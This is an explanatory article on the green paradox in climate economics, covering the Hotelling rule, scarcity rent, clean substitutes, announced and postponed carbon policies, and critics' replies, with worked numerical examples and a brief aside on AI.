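# The green paradox: whether announced restrictions speed up what they aim to limit, in fossil fuels and in AI

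## Finite fuel stocks and the choice of when to sell

The green paradox is the argument in environmental economics that announcing a future limit on fuel use may raise fuel use today. *An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) explains that the announcement lowers the income that owners of coal, oil and gas expect from future sales, which gives them a reason to extract and sell more now.

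The name "green paradox" comes from the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn, who made the argument prominent in 2008. The underlying theory is much older and concerns what it means to own a stock of something that nobody can make more of.

### Selling now or waiting

Unlike a car maker, which can build another car to replace one it sells, an oil owner who sells a barrel today has one fewer to sell later. Hoel (2010), in *Is there a Green Paradox?*, takes up a remark by the economist Peter Sinclair that oil well owners mostly have to decide when to extract, and only secondarily how much.

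Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, treats such owners as investors who hold their wealth as fuel in the ground and money in the capital market. Money earns interest, while fuel in the ground earns a return only if its price rises. An owner will want to hold both only if their returns are equal.

That condition is enough to derive the central result. Suppose extraction costs nothing, the price of a unit of fuel is *p*₁ today and *p*₂ in the next period, and the interest rate is *r*. An owner who sells now and banks the money ends up with (1 + *r*)*p*₁. An owner who waits ends up with *p*₂. If the first sum is larger, every owner wants to sell now; the extra supply pushes today's price down, and because it leaves less fuel for later, it pushes the later price up. If the second sum is larger, owners hold back and the two prices move the other way. The shifting stops only when

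*p*₂ = (1 + *r*)*p*₁.

Economists call this result the Hotelling rule, after the American economist Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1931. For fuel that costs nothing to extract, the price rises at the rate of interest. Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, call the rule an arbitrage condition, meaning that at these prices nobody can gain by moving a sale to another date.

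The rule fixes how fast the price rises, but not the starting price. That depends on a second condition, which is that buyers must purchase exactly the existing stock over the whole period. If the starting price is too high, some fuel goes unsold, and if it is too low, the fuel runs out early.

A two-period example shows both conditions. Many small owners together hold 100 units of fuel. Extraction is free, interest from one period to the next is 10 per cent, and the price in each period equals 100 minus the quantity on sale. Here are four ways of dividing the stock between the two periods.

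| Units sold now | Price now | Price now plus interest | Units sold later | Price later | Better for an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 66 | 60 | 40 | Sell now |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 50 | Sell now |
| 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 | No difference |
| 60 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 60 | Wait |

Only the third division can last. Owners sell 52.4 units now at a price of 47.6 and 47.6 units later at a price of 52.4, which is 10 per cent higher. Each unit is worth 47.6 in today's money whenever its owner sells it, so the whole stock is worth about 4,760.

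A higher interest rate leads owners to sell more now and less later. They would sell 50 units in each period at an interest rate of zero, but 60 now and 40 later at 50 per cent. The division also depends on competition. A single owner of all 100 units would take into account that each extra sale lowers the price of the others, and with these numbers would sell 50 units in each period. The Hotelling rule in this form applies to competitive markets, and most of the literature on the green paradox starts from that case.

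### Scarcity rent

Real fuel costs money to extract, so the owner can bank only the price minus the extraction cost. This difference, which exists because the stock is finite, is the *scarcity rent*. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, calls it a royalty and writes the price as the sum of extraction cost and royalty. When the extraction cost is constant, the Hotelling rule applies only to the scarcity rent, which rises at the rate of interest in a competitive market.

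The price then rises more slowly than interest. If each unit in the example costs 20 to extract, owners sell 51.4 units in the first period at a price of 48.6 and the remaining 48.6 units in the second at 51.4. The rent rises from 28.6 to 31.4, the required 10 per cent, while the price rises by only about 6 per cent.

Where the rent is a small share of the price, the rule can hold for a long time with little visible effect on the price. Nordhaus gives the example of a fuel whose rent starts at 5 per cent of its price, with interest at 10 per cent a year. The price rises 8 per cent in the first decade, 19 per cent in the second and 41 per cent in the third, and the rate keeps climbing after that. He warns that the increase can surprise producers who have simply extrapolated from past prices.

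Extraction costs rise when owners use up the cheap deposits first. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn 2008) models this by making the cost of a unit depend on how much fuel is left. An owner deciding when to sell a particular unit still compares the interest on its net price with the gain from a higher price later. But each unit costs more to extract than the last, so the rent on whatever the owner is currently selling grows more slowly than interest.

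### The price of a substitute

Prices cannot rise at the rate of interest for ever, because buyers will eventually switch to something else. A *clean substitute* is an energy source that can replace fossil fuel and so limits its future price. Economists call it a backstop, after Nordhaus's term "backstop technology". Nordhaus had in mind nuclear power from breeder or fusion reactors, while Van der Ploeg and Withagen have in mind wind and solar power. In the simplest models, the substitute does everything fossil fuel does and is available in unlimited amounts at a constant cost, though no existing energy source fits that description well.

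The substitute affects the price of fuel long before anyone uses it. Nordhaus works backwards from the date on which buyers switch. On that date a unit of fuel can cost no more than the substitute. In earlier years its rent must be lower by exactly the interest that an owner could have earned in between. If *b* is the cost of the substitute, *T* the number of years until the switch, and extraction is free, the rent today is

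*b* / (1 + *r*)^*T*.

If a substitute costs 100, interest is 10 per cent a year and the switch to it is 24 years away, the rent today is about 10. If the stock is twice as large, or buyers use half as much each year, the switch is 48 years away and the rent is about 1. So the value of a barrel in the ground depends heavily on guesses about technology and demand decades ahead. News that lowers the expected future price also lowers what an owner gives up by selling today. Sinn's case that expected climate policy speeds up extraction starts from this link.

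Nordhaus had doubts about how many owners reason this way. To follow the rule, an owner needs a view of prices over several decades, and there are no markets for fuel delivered that far ahead. Investors who plan to hold a deposit for a year or two need only guess next year's price, and their guesses can agree with one another for a long while even if they do not fit the amount of fuel that exists. Nordhaus thought very few planners had the ability, or perhaps the desire, to check such guesses against the stock. He offered these doubts as a reason to distrust resource markets in general, long before anyone wrote about a green paradox, but they apply to any prediction that owners will react now to a law that starts in twenty years.

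### The gap between announcement and effect

Fuel owners have no time to sell ahead of a rule that is unexpected and takes effect the day it is announced, but few rules are like this. The *implementation lag* is the time between a rule's announcement and the date it takes effect. In *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy*, Van der Werf and Di Maria (2011) attribute this lag to slow negotiation, administrative procedure, and a wish to let companies and households adjust cheaply. Their example is the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Governments adopted it in December 1997, it came into force in February 2005, and its first commitment period began in 2008. Fuel owners therefore had about ten years' notice before the limits applied.

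*Absolute abundance and relative scarcity*, by Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf, models an emissions quota that is announced before it takes effect. In the model, emissions rise between the announcement and the start of the quota. The quota limits how much fuel people can burn while it binds, so more of the stock has to be extracted at other times.

### Why the date of an emission matters

Even if the same 100 units burn in the end, it matters whether 52 or 57 of them burn first. Unlike a pollutant that disperses within days, carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and the amount there at any time determines how strongly it warms the planet. Forests and oceans remove part of it, but slowly. Sinn cites estimates that they absorb about 55 per cent of emissions over a century and at most 75 per cent over three centuries, while the rest stays in the air practically for ever. Burning a tonne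 in 2030 instead of 2060 therefore adds thirty years of warming and leaves people less time to adapt. Economists also discount, meaning they count a given loss as smaller the later it comes. Gerlagh (2010) accordingly assumes in *Too Much Oil* that an early emission does more damage, in today's money, than a late one. This holds as long as the harm from one more tonne grows more slowly than the rate of interest. Hoel points out that it would fail if people cared only about the highest concentration the atmosphere ever reaches. Early emissions would then be slightly less harmful than late ones, because the oceans would have absorbed some of them before the peak, but he finds this case somewhat implausible.

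### Weak and strong versions

Selling early can thus do harm even if total sales stay the same. But an expected policy may also change the total, for instance by making the most expensive deposits unprofitable to extract. Gerlagh introduced two terms to distinguish these effects, and most later work uses them. In a *weak green paradox*, an expected policy or substitute raises near-term emissions. In a *strong green paradox*, it also raises the total damage from climate change, discounted to today.

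In the two-period example, suppose each unit of fuel does damage worth 10 in the period when it is burned. At 10 per cent interest, the damage from a unit burned in the second period is worth about 9.1 in today's money. Suppose also that an expected policy leads owners to sell 5 more units in the first period.

- If they sell 5 fewer units in the second period, damage rises by 50 and falls by about 45. Both versions of the paradox hold.
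- If they sell 10 fewer units in the second period and leave 5 in the ground for good, damage rises by 50 and falls by about 91. The weak version holds and the strong one does not.

The break-even point is a fall of 5.5 units in later sales. In this example, a policy that keeps even a modest amount of fuel in the ground offsets a fair amount of early selling. At higher interest rates, though, the later savings count for less.

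Van der Werf and Di Maria also look at total extraction, the natural measure for anyone who thinks of the climate problem as a fixed carbon budget. Sinn (2015) disagrees with that view and sees no clear reason why cutting total extraction should count for more than delaying it. Gerlagh adds that neither version of the paradox measures overall welfare, since a cheaper substitute also benefits everyone who buys energy. If the strong version holds, the substitute does not deserve an extra subsidy on climate grounds.

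### Where the parties differ

Few economists dispute the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether it describes the position of fuel owners. One doubt is whether the stock is scarce. Sinn gives a figure of about 900 billion tonnes of carbon for the reserves that were worth extracting when he wrote, and 4,000 billion or more for the wider resources, most of it coal. Gerlagh remarks that coal is cheap partly because it is not scarce in the way oil and gas are. An owner whose fuel earns almost no scarcity rent has little to protect by selling early.

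The green paradox also depends on whether producers can speed up extraction. Robert Cairns, an economist at McGill University, argues in a paper summarised by the Carbon Tax Center that the wells a company has already drilled limit how much oil and gas it can produce now. New wells take money and time, and investors may stop building them if they expect a rule to make such long-lived equipment unprofitable. Activity then falls before the rule starts, which is called the divestment effect.

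Hoel thinks a government might be able to commit to a carbon tax for 10 to 15 years, but fuel owners need to look much further ahead. They have to act on the policies they expect from later governments, which may be stricter or laxer than the one announced.

Whether a similar effect occurs in AI is also uncertain. AI companies have no finite stock to sell now or later, so the Hotelling rule would not explain any rush to act before expected restrictions.

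## The case that expected climate policy speeds up extraction

Sinn complains that governments' climate policies act on the demand for fossil fuel and forget its owners. Insulation, efficient engines, fuel taxes and subsidised wind power all make buyers want less coal, oil and gas. But the owners decide how much to extract each year, and Sinn asks what such policies can achieve if the owners do not go along with them.

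Sinn starts with an extreme case in which fossil fuel owners keep to their extraction plans whatever the price. If some countries then cut their fuel use, the world price falls until other countries buy all the fuel the first group gave up, so emissions stay the same. He compares the countries with limits under the Kyoto Protocol to churchgoers who put money in the collection tray while the people behind them take it out. More efficient engines do not help either, because a tonne of carbon yields the same amount of carbon dioxide however well the engine burns it.

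Fossil fuel owners do react to prices, but they may react to climate policy by extracting faster. A policy that reduces demand both now and later has two opposite effects on current extraction. It lowers today's price, which makes selling now less attractive, and it lowers future prices, which makes waiting less attractive. Sinn argues that nobody should recommend such a policy as a climate measure without showing that the first effect is larger. He expects the second to be larger when policies tighten over time. In *The Green Paradox* (2012), the book that brought the argument to a wider public, Sinn argues that owners are already producing faster to get ahead of future regulation.

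Sinn's model also assumes that owners will eventually sell their whole stock. He defends this by arguing that nothing will replace fossil fuel in every use. He finds it hard to imagine helicopters and fighter planes running on hydrogen, and growing enough biofuel for the world's transport would take an area as large as all the world's farmland. Extraction is also so profitable that oil and gas prices would have to fall by more than four-fifths to make it unprofitable, according to the *Times Higher Education* review of the 2012 book. Critics reply that the most expensive deposits may become unprofitable well before that. In *Potential Counterproductivity of Second-Best Climate Policies*, van der Ploeg (2016) judges that the benefit of leaving fuel in the ground can outweigh the harm from the early rise in emissions if buyers respond little to prices, owners respond strongly, and people discount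 future climate damage only slightly.

### What an owner gains by waiting

If a barrel sells for *P*, costs *g* to extract and will sell for Δ*P* more in a year's time, the Hotelling rule takes the form

*r* = Δ*P* / (*P* − *g*).

Sinn then adds the risk of expropriation. A ruling family with an oil field may fear that a rival will seize it, and if the chance of this is *π* a year, the expected gain from waiting drops to Δ*P* − *π*(*P* − *g*). The condition becomes

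*r* + *π* = Δ*P* / (*P* − *g*).

A 5 per cent yearly risk of losing the field therefore affects the owner like an interest rate five points higher. In the two-period example with 10 per cent interest and 100 units of fuel that costs nothing to extract, owners sold 52.4 units in the first period. If they see a 10 per cent chance of losing the rest before the second period, they sell 55 units in the first.

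Sinn thinks this risk matters a great deal in practice, because Venezuela, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union held between 70 and 80 per cent of the world's oil reserves when he wrote. The evidence he cites is less clear. The economists Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found that political risk can slow oil extraction, because it also discourages investment in new fields and equipment. They also found that frequent coups and constitutional changes speed up extraction, and that dictators conserve more oil than democracies do. Sinn takes the last result as support for his view, arguing that democracy threatens the clans who own the oil.

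Expropriation transfers fuel from one owner to another, so the original owner loses but society as a whole does not. Climate damage is a loss to society that the owner does not bear. Owners ought to ignore the risk of expropriation and consider climate damage, but they do the opposite, and both mistakes lead them to extract too early.

### Taxes that rise over time

A tax that takes a fixed share of an owner's profit does not affect when the owner sells. An owner who will lose 30 per cent of the profit in any year cannot reduce that share by selling earlier or later. If the share rises over time, the owner keeps less by waiting. When the part that owners keep shrinks by 2 per cent a year, they behave as if the interest rate were two percentage points higher. Sinn (2009), in a short comment also titled *The Green Paradox*, called such a policy "an announced expropriation".

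Many carbon taxes are instead a fixed sum on each unit of fuel. Sinn draws on *Surprise Price Shifts, Tax Changes and the Supply Behaviour of Resource Extracting Firms* (Long and Sinn, 1985) for a rule about how such taxes affect extraction. If the tax per unit grows at the owner's discount rate, which is the interest rate plus any risk of expropriation, extraction does not change, because the tax costs the owner the same amount in today's money whenever the fuel is sold. A tax that grows faster speeds extraction up, and one that grows more slowly delays it.

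The two-period example shows why. Suppose owners learn that the government will tax each unit by 20 in the second period. If they went on selling 52.4 units now, they would receive 47.6 for a unit today and only 32.4 for a unit later, so all of them would rather sell today. They bring sales forward until the two are again equally good:

(price later − 20) = 1.1 × (price now).

With the demand assumed in the example, the later price equals *q*, the number of units sold in the first period. Then *q* − 20 = 1.1 × (100 − *q*), so *q* = 61.9. Owners sell 9.5 more units in the first period than they would without the tax, even though the tax brings in no revenue in that period.

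A first-period tax of 18.2, which is 20 discounted by one period's interest, cancels this effect. The table shows this case and others.

| Tax now | Tax later | Units sold now | Owner receives now | Owner receives later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| 18.2 | 20 | 52.4 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 51.4 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
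| 20 | 0 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 41.9 |

In every row, owners receive 10 per cent more for fuel sold later than for fuel sold now. With taxes of 18.2 now and 20 later, owners lose almost two-fifths of the value of their fuel but still sell it on the same dates, so the taxes raise money without helping the climate. A tax of 20 in both periods delays the sale of a little fuel, because the tax's value in today's money falls over time.

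Using the earlier figures of 10 for the damage from a unit burned now and 9.1 for one burned later, we find that the 9.5 units owners bring forward under the later tax raise total discounted damage by just under 1 per cent. Both the weak and the strong green paradox hold in this example, but the strong effect is small because the fuel burns only one short period sooner.

Sinn's main case is a tax set as a percentage of the price. Without extraction costs, a constant tax rate doesn't change the speed of extraction. With extraction costs, the rate can rise without speeding up extraction, as long as it grows no faster than the discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. Sinn puts extraction costs in 2006 at about $10 a barrel, or about 15 per cent of the oil price of about $65. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the tax rate could then grow by about 1.5 per cent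 a year, so a 20 per cent tax could reach about 23 per cent in ten years. A faster rise would lead owners to sell sooner.

Governments often plan much steeper increases than that. Van der Ploeg remarks that politicians dislike pricing carbon themselves and prefer to make commitments for their successors. Even if a government announced a constant tax, owners might not believe it would stay constant, since voters would probably ask for a higher one as the planet warmed.

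### Clean substitutes

In the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*, Sinn extends the rule from taxes to climate policies in general. He defines the price wedge at each date as the amount by which a policy would lower the price owners receive if they kept to their old extraction plans. Owners extract sooner if the present value of the wedge grows over time, later if it shrinks, and on the same schedule if it stays constant.

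A subsidy for wind or solar power can have the same effect as a tax. Suppose clean energy will replace 20 units of fossil fuel demand in the second period, whatever the price. Buyers will then pay 20 less per unit at each level of fuel sales. For the owners, this is the same as a tax of 20, so they again sell 61.9 units now. If the clean energy were available in both periods, they would sell 51.4 units now, slightly fewer than with no clean energy.

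A perfect clean substitute, available without limit in the second period at a cost of 40, caps the price of fuel in that period at 40. A unit left in the ground is therefore worth 40 / 1.1 = 36.4 today. Owners sell 63.6 units now and 36.4 units later, and the substitute supplies the other 23.6 units that buyers want in the second period at a price of 40.

Sinn doubts that wind and solar power will ever set such a firm limit on prices, because their output varies with the weather. He calculated that Germany would have needed 3,500 pumped-storage plants to smooth its wind and solar power in 2013, more than a hundred times as many as it had. Past a certain point, he argued, wind and solar would need fossil fuel plants as backup and could raise the demand for fuel. Batteries have become much cheaper since he wrote, which weakens this objection. The green paradox does not require a firm limit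 on prices, however, because a partial substitute is enough to lower future prices.

When only some countries adopt a policy, the early rise in emissions happens in the others. Sinn considers a group of countries whose emissions cap gets stricter each year. Consumers elsewhere buy the fuel that the group gives up, plus the extra fuel that owners extract because they expect stricter caps. For a time, emissions elsewhere rise by more than the group's emissions fall.

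### A cap announced forty years ahead

Two periods are too few to show how a distant policy affects the present. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, model time as continuous, with a limit on fuel use that starts decades after it is announced. The limit comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, an emissions trading proposal that the United States Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. The bill would have required emissions to fall by 83 per cent by 2050.

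Take a stock of 100 units that costs nothing to extract, and let the model start in 2010. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the price of fuel rises by 3 per cent a year. Norman and Schlenker use a demand elasticity of 0.59, which means that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces use by 0.59 per cent. Use therefore falls by 0.59 × 3 = 1.77 per cent a year. If it falls at that rate for ever, it adds up to the whole stock only if owners start by selling 1.77 per cent of the stock a year:

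initial extraction = interest rate × demand elasticity × stock = 0.03 × 0.59 × 100 = 1.77 units a year.

Without a cap, use would fall to about half its initial level by 2050 and would not fall by 83 per cent, to 0.30 units a year, until about 2110. The cap limits use to 0.30 units a year from 2050 onwards. Owners cannot sell as much as they had planned between 2050 and 2110, so they have to sell the difference at other times.

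To find out how much earlier sales increase, let *x* be the factor by which the cap raises initial extraction. Between 2010 and 2050, owners would have sold 50.7 units without the cap, and with it they sell 50.7*x*. From 2050 they sell 0.30 units a year until demand has fallen far enough for the cap to stop mattering. If *x* were 1, this would take 60 years and use 18.1 units. A larger *x* means cheaper fuel and stronger demand at every date, so the cap binds for longer, and the total is 18.1 + 17 ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. After that, 17 units remain for all later years. The three amounts must add up to the stock:

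50.7*x* + (18.1 + 17 ln *x*) + 17 = 100.

The solution is *x* ≈ 1.21. Owners initially extract about 21 per cent more than they would without the cap, or 2.15 units a year instead of 1.77. To sell that much, they must accept a starting price about 28 per cent lower.

| Period | Units sold without the cap | Units sold with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2050 | 50.7 | 61.6 |
| From 2050 until demand no longer exceeds the cap level | 32.3 | 21.4 |
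| All later years | 17.0 | 17.0 |

The middle period ends in 2110 without the cap and, by Norman and Schlenker's estimate, in 2122 with it. The cap shifts about 14 units out of the years from 2050 to 2110. About 11 of these are extracted before 2050 instead and the other 3 after 2110, so none stay in the ground.

The calculation illustrates how the argument works, but Norman and Schlenker warn against reading the model as a projection of oil use. It leaves out population growth, economic growth and new discoveries, and it lets producers start and stop extraction at once. It also assumes that the cap is certain and covers all fuel use, while the bill covered one country and failed. They estimate from actual oil prices that the bill's passage would have raised world oil use by about 2 per cent.

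How much an expected policy speeds up extraction also depends on whether it takes effect suddenly or gradually. A limit that sharply cuts fuel use on a known date gives owners a strong reason to sell before then. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models a carbon price that rises smoothly along a path owners fully foresee. In that model, any green paradox is small, and the later fall in extraction soon outweighs it.

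### When nobody knows the date

Owners rarely know when, or if, a strict policy will arrive. The simplest way to model this is to give the policy the same chance of arriving in every year. If the policy would make the remaining fuel worthless, the owner is in the same position as an owner facing expropriation in Sinn's account, with *π* now the yearly chance of the policy. Owners then extract faster as soon as they think the policy is possible, even if it never arrives.

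*A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (Barnett, 2024) models an economy that uses a limited stock of oil, an unlimited supply of coal, and clean energy. Fossil fuel use ends at an unknown time, and the yearly chance of this depends on warming. The chance is zero until the planet has warmed by 1.25 degrees, and it climbs steeply at around 2 degrees. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare, including the damage from warming, decides how much fuel to extract.

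If the risk is that a breakthrough in clean technology will end fossil fuel use, the planner extracts more oil from the start and increases extraction as the planet warms. Barnett calls this a "run on fossil fuel". After 45 years the planet has warmed by about 2.05 degrees, compared with 1.85 degrees in a version of the model without that risk. Coal use is lower than in that version. The model doesn't treat coal as a limited stock, so the planner has no reason to rush to use it before it loses its value.

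When a 100 per cent tax, rather than the breakthrough, ends fossil fuel use, the planner does the opposite and holds back both oil and coal, because the tax harms the economy much more. If the tax arrives after 50 years, output falls by about 14 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent after the breakthrough. Since warming makes the tax more likely, the planner burns less fuel to delay it.

This "reverse run" is only a limited counterexample to Sinn, who had taxes in mind, because it requires a decision-maker who controls enough fuel to influence the world's temperature and, through it, the politics of climate change. A single owner among many cannot postpone a tax by leaving oil in the ground. Barnett also solves a version in which the decision-maker disregards part of emissions' effect on the climate. Extraction then goes up under both kinds of risk, and the reverse run can disappear. That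 version is closer to the position of the competitive owners in Sinn's argument, although a large state producer, or several acting together, may have some of the planner's reasons for restraint.

Acharya, Giglio, Pastore and colleagues (2025) likewise find that expected changes, such as higher carbon taxes and limits on new production capacity, differ in their effects on companies and energy prices. Predicting what owners will do therefore requires knowing which climate policy they expect.

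### Policies announced and then postponed

Governments often announce a climate policy and then put it off. *Announcing is Bad, Delaying is Worse* (Jus and Meier, 2012) gives several examples. An Australian task force proposed emissions trading by 2010, the government delayed it until after 2012, and a carbon tax took its place. In 2011, with the first Kyoto commitments about to expire, governments set out to agree by 2015 on a successor that would take effect only in 2020.

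Jus and Meier study an owner of fossil fuels who expects a tax to start on a certain date and learns on that date that it will start later. The owner has already sold more to get ahead of the tax. The postponement creates a second untaxed period, in which the owner again sells more than planned. Jus and Meier prove that by any date, total extraction is higher than if the government had announced the later start from the beginning.

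A third period in the numerical example illustrates this. Owners hold 150 units, demand is the same in each period, and interest between periods is 10 per cent. A tax is due to start at 20 in the second period and rise to 22 in the third, so it grows at the rate of interest. If the government postpones the tax, owners pay nothing in the second period and 22 in the third.

| Policy | Sold in period one | Sold by the end of period two |
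|---|---|---|
| No tax | 54.7 | 104.8 |
| Tax announced for period two, and kept | 67.4 | 111.5 |
| Tax announced for period three, and kept | 61.3 | 118.8 |
| Tax announced for period two, then postponed to period three | 67.4 | 122.0 |

Owners extract the most early on when the tax is postponed. They sell as much in the first period as if the tax were about to start, and in the second they sell 54.6 units instead of the 44.1 they would have sold under the tax.

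Jus and Meier prove their result for a single owner with a monopoly, while the example has many competing owners. They expect it to hold in other markets, since every owner has the same reasons to sell before a tax and during a reprieve. The result does require owners to believe the first announcement. After several postponements, they might assume that any official date will slip, and the rush to sell before it would be smaller. The government would also find it harder to persuade anyone to invest in preparing for the rule.

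### Sinn's remedies

Owners extract sooner when they expect prices to worsen over time, so a tax that starts high and then falls would in theory counter the problem. In the two-period example, a tax of 20 now and nothing later reduces first-period sales to 41.9 units. But Sinn thinks no government could credibly promise to cut carbon taxes while the planet warms. A constant tax per unit is easier to defend, though owners may still expect it to rise. Paying owners to keep fuel underground would address the problem most directly, but he considers it politically impossible to ask countries already suffering from high oil prices to pay oil producers to sell less.

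He prefers to limit quantities through a "Super-Kyoto" agreement, under which all countries that consume fuel would join one emissions trading system. Governments would decide how much the world burns each year, and companies would trade permits within that total. No country would be left to buy the fuel that others gave up. The consuming countries would also act as a single large buyer, pushing down the price they pay fuel owners, which gives them a financial reason to join.

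The system has to cover nearly all emissions to work. When Sinn wrote in 2008, countries with binding Kyoto limits produced only 29 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions, and adding the United States, China, India and Australia would have raised the share to about three-quarters. Countries that both own and consume fuel would have good reason to stay out because the system would reduce the value of their reserves. Sinn also worried about giving so much central planning to a body like the United Nations.

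The agreement would also have to take effect quickly, before owners have time to react. A worldwide cap that governments announce now and apply in 2050 is the policy in Norman and Schlenker's model. It reliably limits extraction once it is in force, but it doesn't stop owners from rushing to extract before 2050.

Sinn would supplement the trading system with a tax on the income that fuel owners earn from financial investments. If interest is taxable and the growing value of fuel in the ground is not, selling fuel to invest the money becomes less attractive. Unlike a carbon tax, this tax affects extraction through its level rather than its rate of change, so a mistake about its future path cannot make it backfire. Governments would have to close tax havens to stop owners from moving their money out of reach.

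How much a tax on interest would slow extraction depends on how far ahead owners look. In the two-period example with 10 per cent interest, a 50 per cent tax on interest lowers first-period sales only from 52.4 units to 51.2. If the periods are further apart and interest between them is 50 per cent, the same tax lowers sales from 60 to 55.6. The tax would offset little of the extra extraction before a sudden carbon tax, but it could slow extraction over several decades.

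Secure property rights would also slow extraction, because owners who don't fear expropriation discount future income less. Sinn accepts the uncomfortable implication that, on climate grounds alone, it might have been better to keep Saddam Hussein and other oil-owning dictators in power than to threaten them with democracy. He adds that other considerations were involved, but does not try to weigh them.

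Sinn's last two remedies would reduce the carbon in the air without limiting extraction. Power stations can capture carbon dioxide and store it underground, but this needs a great deal of space, because a cubic metre of hard coal produces about 5.4 cubic metres of liquid carbon dioxide. Capturing it also takes about 30 per cent more coal for the same electricity. Sinn expected capture and storage to make little difference to warming, though he thought it a better use of public money than subsidies for wind and solar power. Forests take carbon out of the air without using any fuel. At the time, the world was losing an area of forest one and a half times the size of Ireland every year, and deforestation caused about 18 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. Sinn wanted an international agreement to stop deforestation at once, with rich countries paying poorer ones to plant new forests.

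## The case that anticipation does little harm or cuts emissions

Sinn's argument requires that fuel owners lose money by waiting and that they can extract faster when they want to. Critics dispute both points. They argue that many deposits earn so little scarcity rent that their owners have almost nothing to protect by selling early. They also expect the divestment effect to outweigh any rush to extract, because wells, mines and power stations take years to pay for themselves.

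### Fuel that earns no scarcity rent

In the two-period example, the price in each period equals 100 minus the number of units sold. Suppose each of the 100 units costs 55 to extract. Owners sell as long as the price covers this cost, so they sell 45 units in each period at a price of 55. The other 10 units stay in the ground, because selling them would push the price below the extraction cost.

The scarcity rent is zero here, so owners expect only to cover their cost on each unit, whether they sell it today or later. If the government announces a tax of 20 per unit for the second period, buyers will have to pay 75 then and will want only 25 units. Sales in the first period stay at 45, since owners could sell more only by accepting less than their cost of 55, so there is not even a weak green paradox. The tax leaves 30 units in the ground instead of 10.

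When extraction was free, the same tax led owners to sell 9.5 more units in the first period. An extraction cost of 45 gives a result in between. Without the tax, owners sell the whole stock and earn a rent of 4.8 on each unit they sell now. With the tax, they raise first-period sales from 50.2 units to 55, and stop there because today's price has fallen by 4.8 and only just covers the extraction cost. Extra sales by competitive owners can lower today's price by no more than today's rent, so a small rent allows only a small increase in current sales.

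This matters most for coal, which by Sinn's own figures holds most of the carbon in the world's fossil fuel resources. If coal sells for little more than it costs to dig up, mine owners, like the owners with a cost of 55, have no reason to dig faster now, and an expected limit keeps more coal in the ground later. The green paradox would then apply mainly to oil and gas. A carbon price would also add most to the cost of coal, because coal releases more carbon dioxide per unit of energy than oil or gas.

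Sinn disputes that coal is exempt. In the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy*, he points to German lignite, a soft brown coal. Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world's lignite but accounts for 17 per cent of extraction, more than any other country. He asks what could explain this except mine owners' fear that the Green Party will shut their mines. Another possible explanation is that Germany built large power stations beside its mines decades ago and kept running them. High extraction is weak evidence that owners are rushing unless extraction rose when the threat appeared.

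The two sides also interpret the history of oil prices differently. Sinn believes that the green paradox explains why fossil fuel prices have failed to rise since the 1980s. In April 2015 oil cost about as much, after inflation, as it had just before prices jumped in May 1979. *The End of Oil* (Kellogg 2024) cites earlier work by Morris Adelman and by Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, who argued that oil markets behave as if there were no scarcity rent. If they are right, there was no reason to expect prices to climb at the rate of interest, and a rush to extract isn't needed to explain why they didn't.

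### Deposits that become more expensive

Suppose instead that extraction costs rise evenly as owners use up the cheap deposits, from nothing for the first unit to 100 for the hundredth. Without a tax, owners extract 35.3 units now and 32.4 later. They stop when the next unit would cost 67.6, the most buyers will pay.

A tax of 20 in the second period now has two effects. Owners of cheap deposits still earn a rent, and some of them sell sooner to avoid the tax, so first-period sales rise by 5.9 units to 41.2. The tax also makes the most expensive deposits unprofitable, and second-period sales fall by 12.9 units to 19.4. The weak green paradox therefore holds, but the strong one does not.

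The table shows the tax's effect in each version of the example. The last column uses the earlier damage figures of 10 for a unit burned now and 9.1 for one burned later.

| Cost of extracting a unit | Change in units sold now | Change in units sold later | Extra units left in the ground | Change in discounted damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9.5 | −9.5 | 0 | +9 |
| 45 | +4.8 | −14.8 | 10 | −87 |
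| 55 | 0 | −20 | 20 | −182 |
| Rises from 0 to 100 | +5.9 | −12.9 | 7.1 | −59 |

Gerlagh reached the same conclusion for a cheaper clean substitute. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2013), in *Going Full Circle*, set out his three cases. If every unit of fuel costs the same to extract and the substitute can replace it perfectly, a cheaper substitute causes both a weak and a strong green paradox. If extraction costs rise linearly with the amount already extracted and demand is linear, emissions still rise at first, but the benefit of leaving more fuel in the ground outweighs the damage from that rise. In the third case, extraction costs are constant but the substitute can only partly replace fossil fuel. A cheaper substitute reduces the owners' rents and spreads fuel use over a longer period without raising current supply, so even the weak paradox disappears.

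Sinn, by contrast, argued that a partial substitute was enough to bring sales forward, as it did in the two-period example. The results differ because of when the substitute reduces demand. In the example, clean energy arrived in the second period and reduced demand only then. In Gerlagh's third case, it competes with fossil fuel throughout, so it also lowers what owners can earn today.

The substitute's cost also matters. In the version with rising extraction costs, suppose a perfect substitute becomes available in the second period at a cost of 60. Nobody will then extract a unit that costs more than 60. Owners sell 41.7 units now and 18.3 later, and leave 40 in the ground instead of 32.4. When extraction was free, a substitute costing 40 left nothing in the ground, because every unit was still worth selling.

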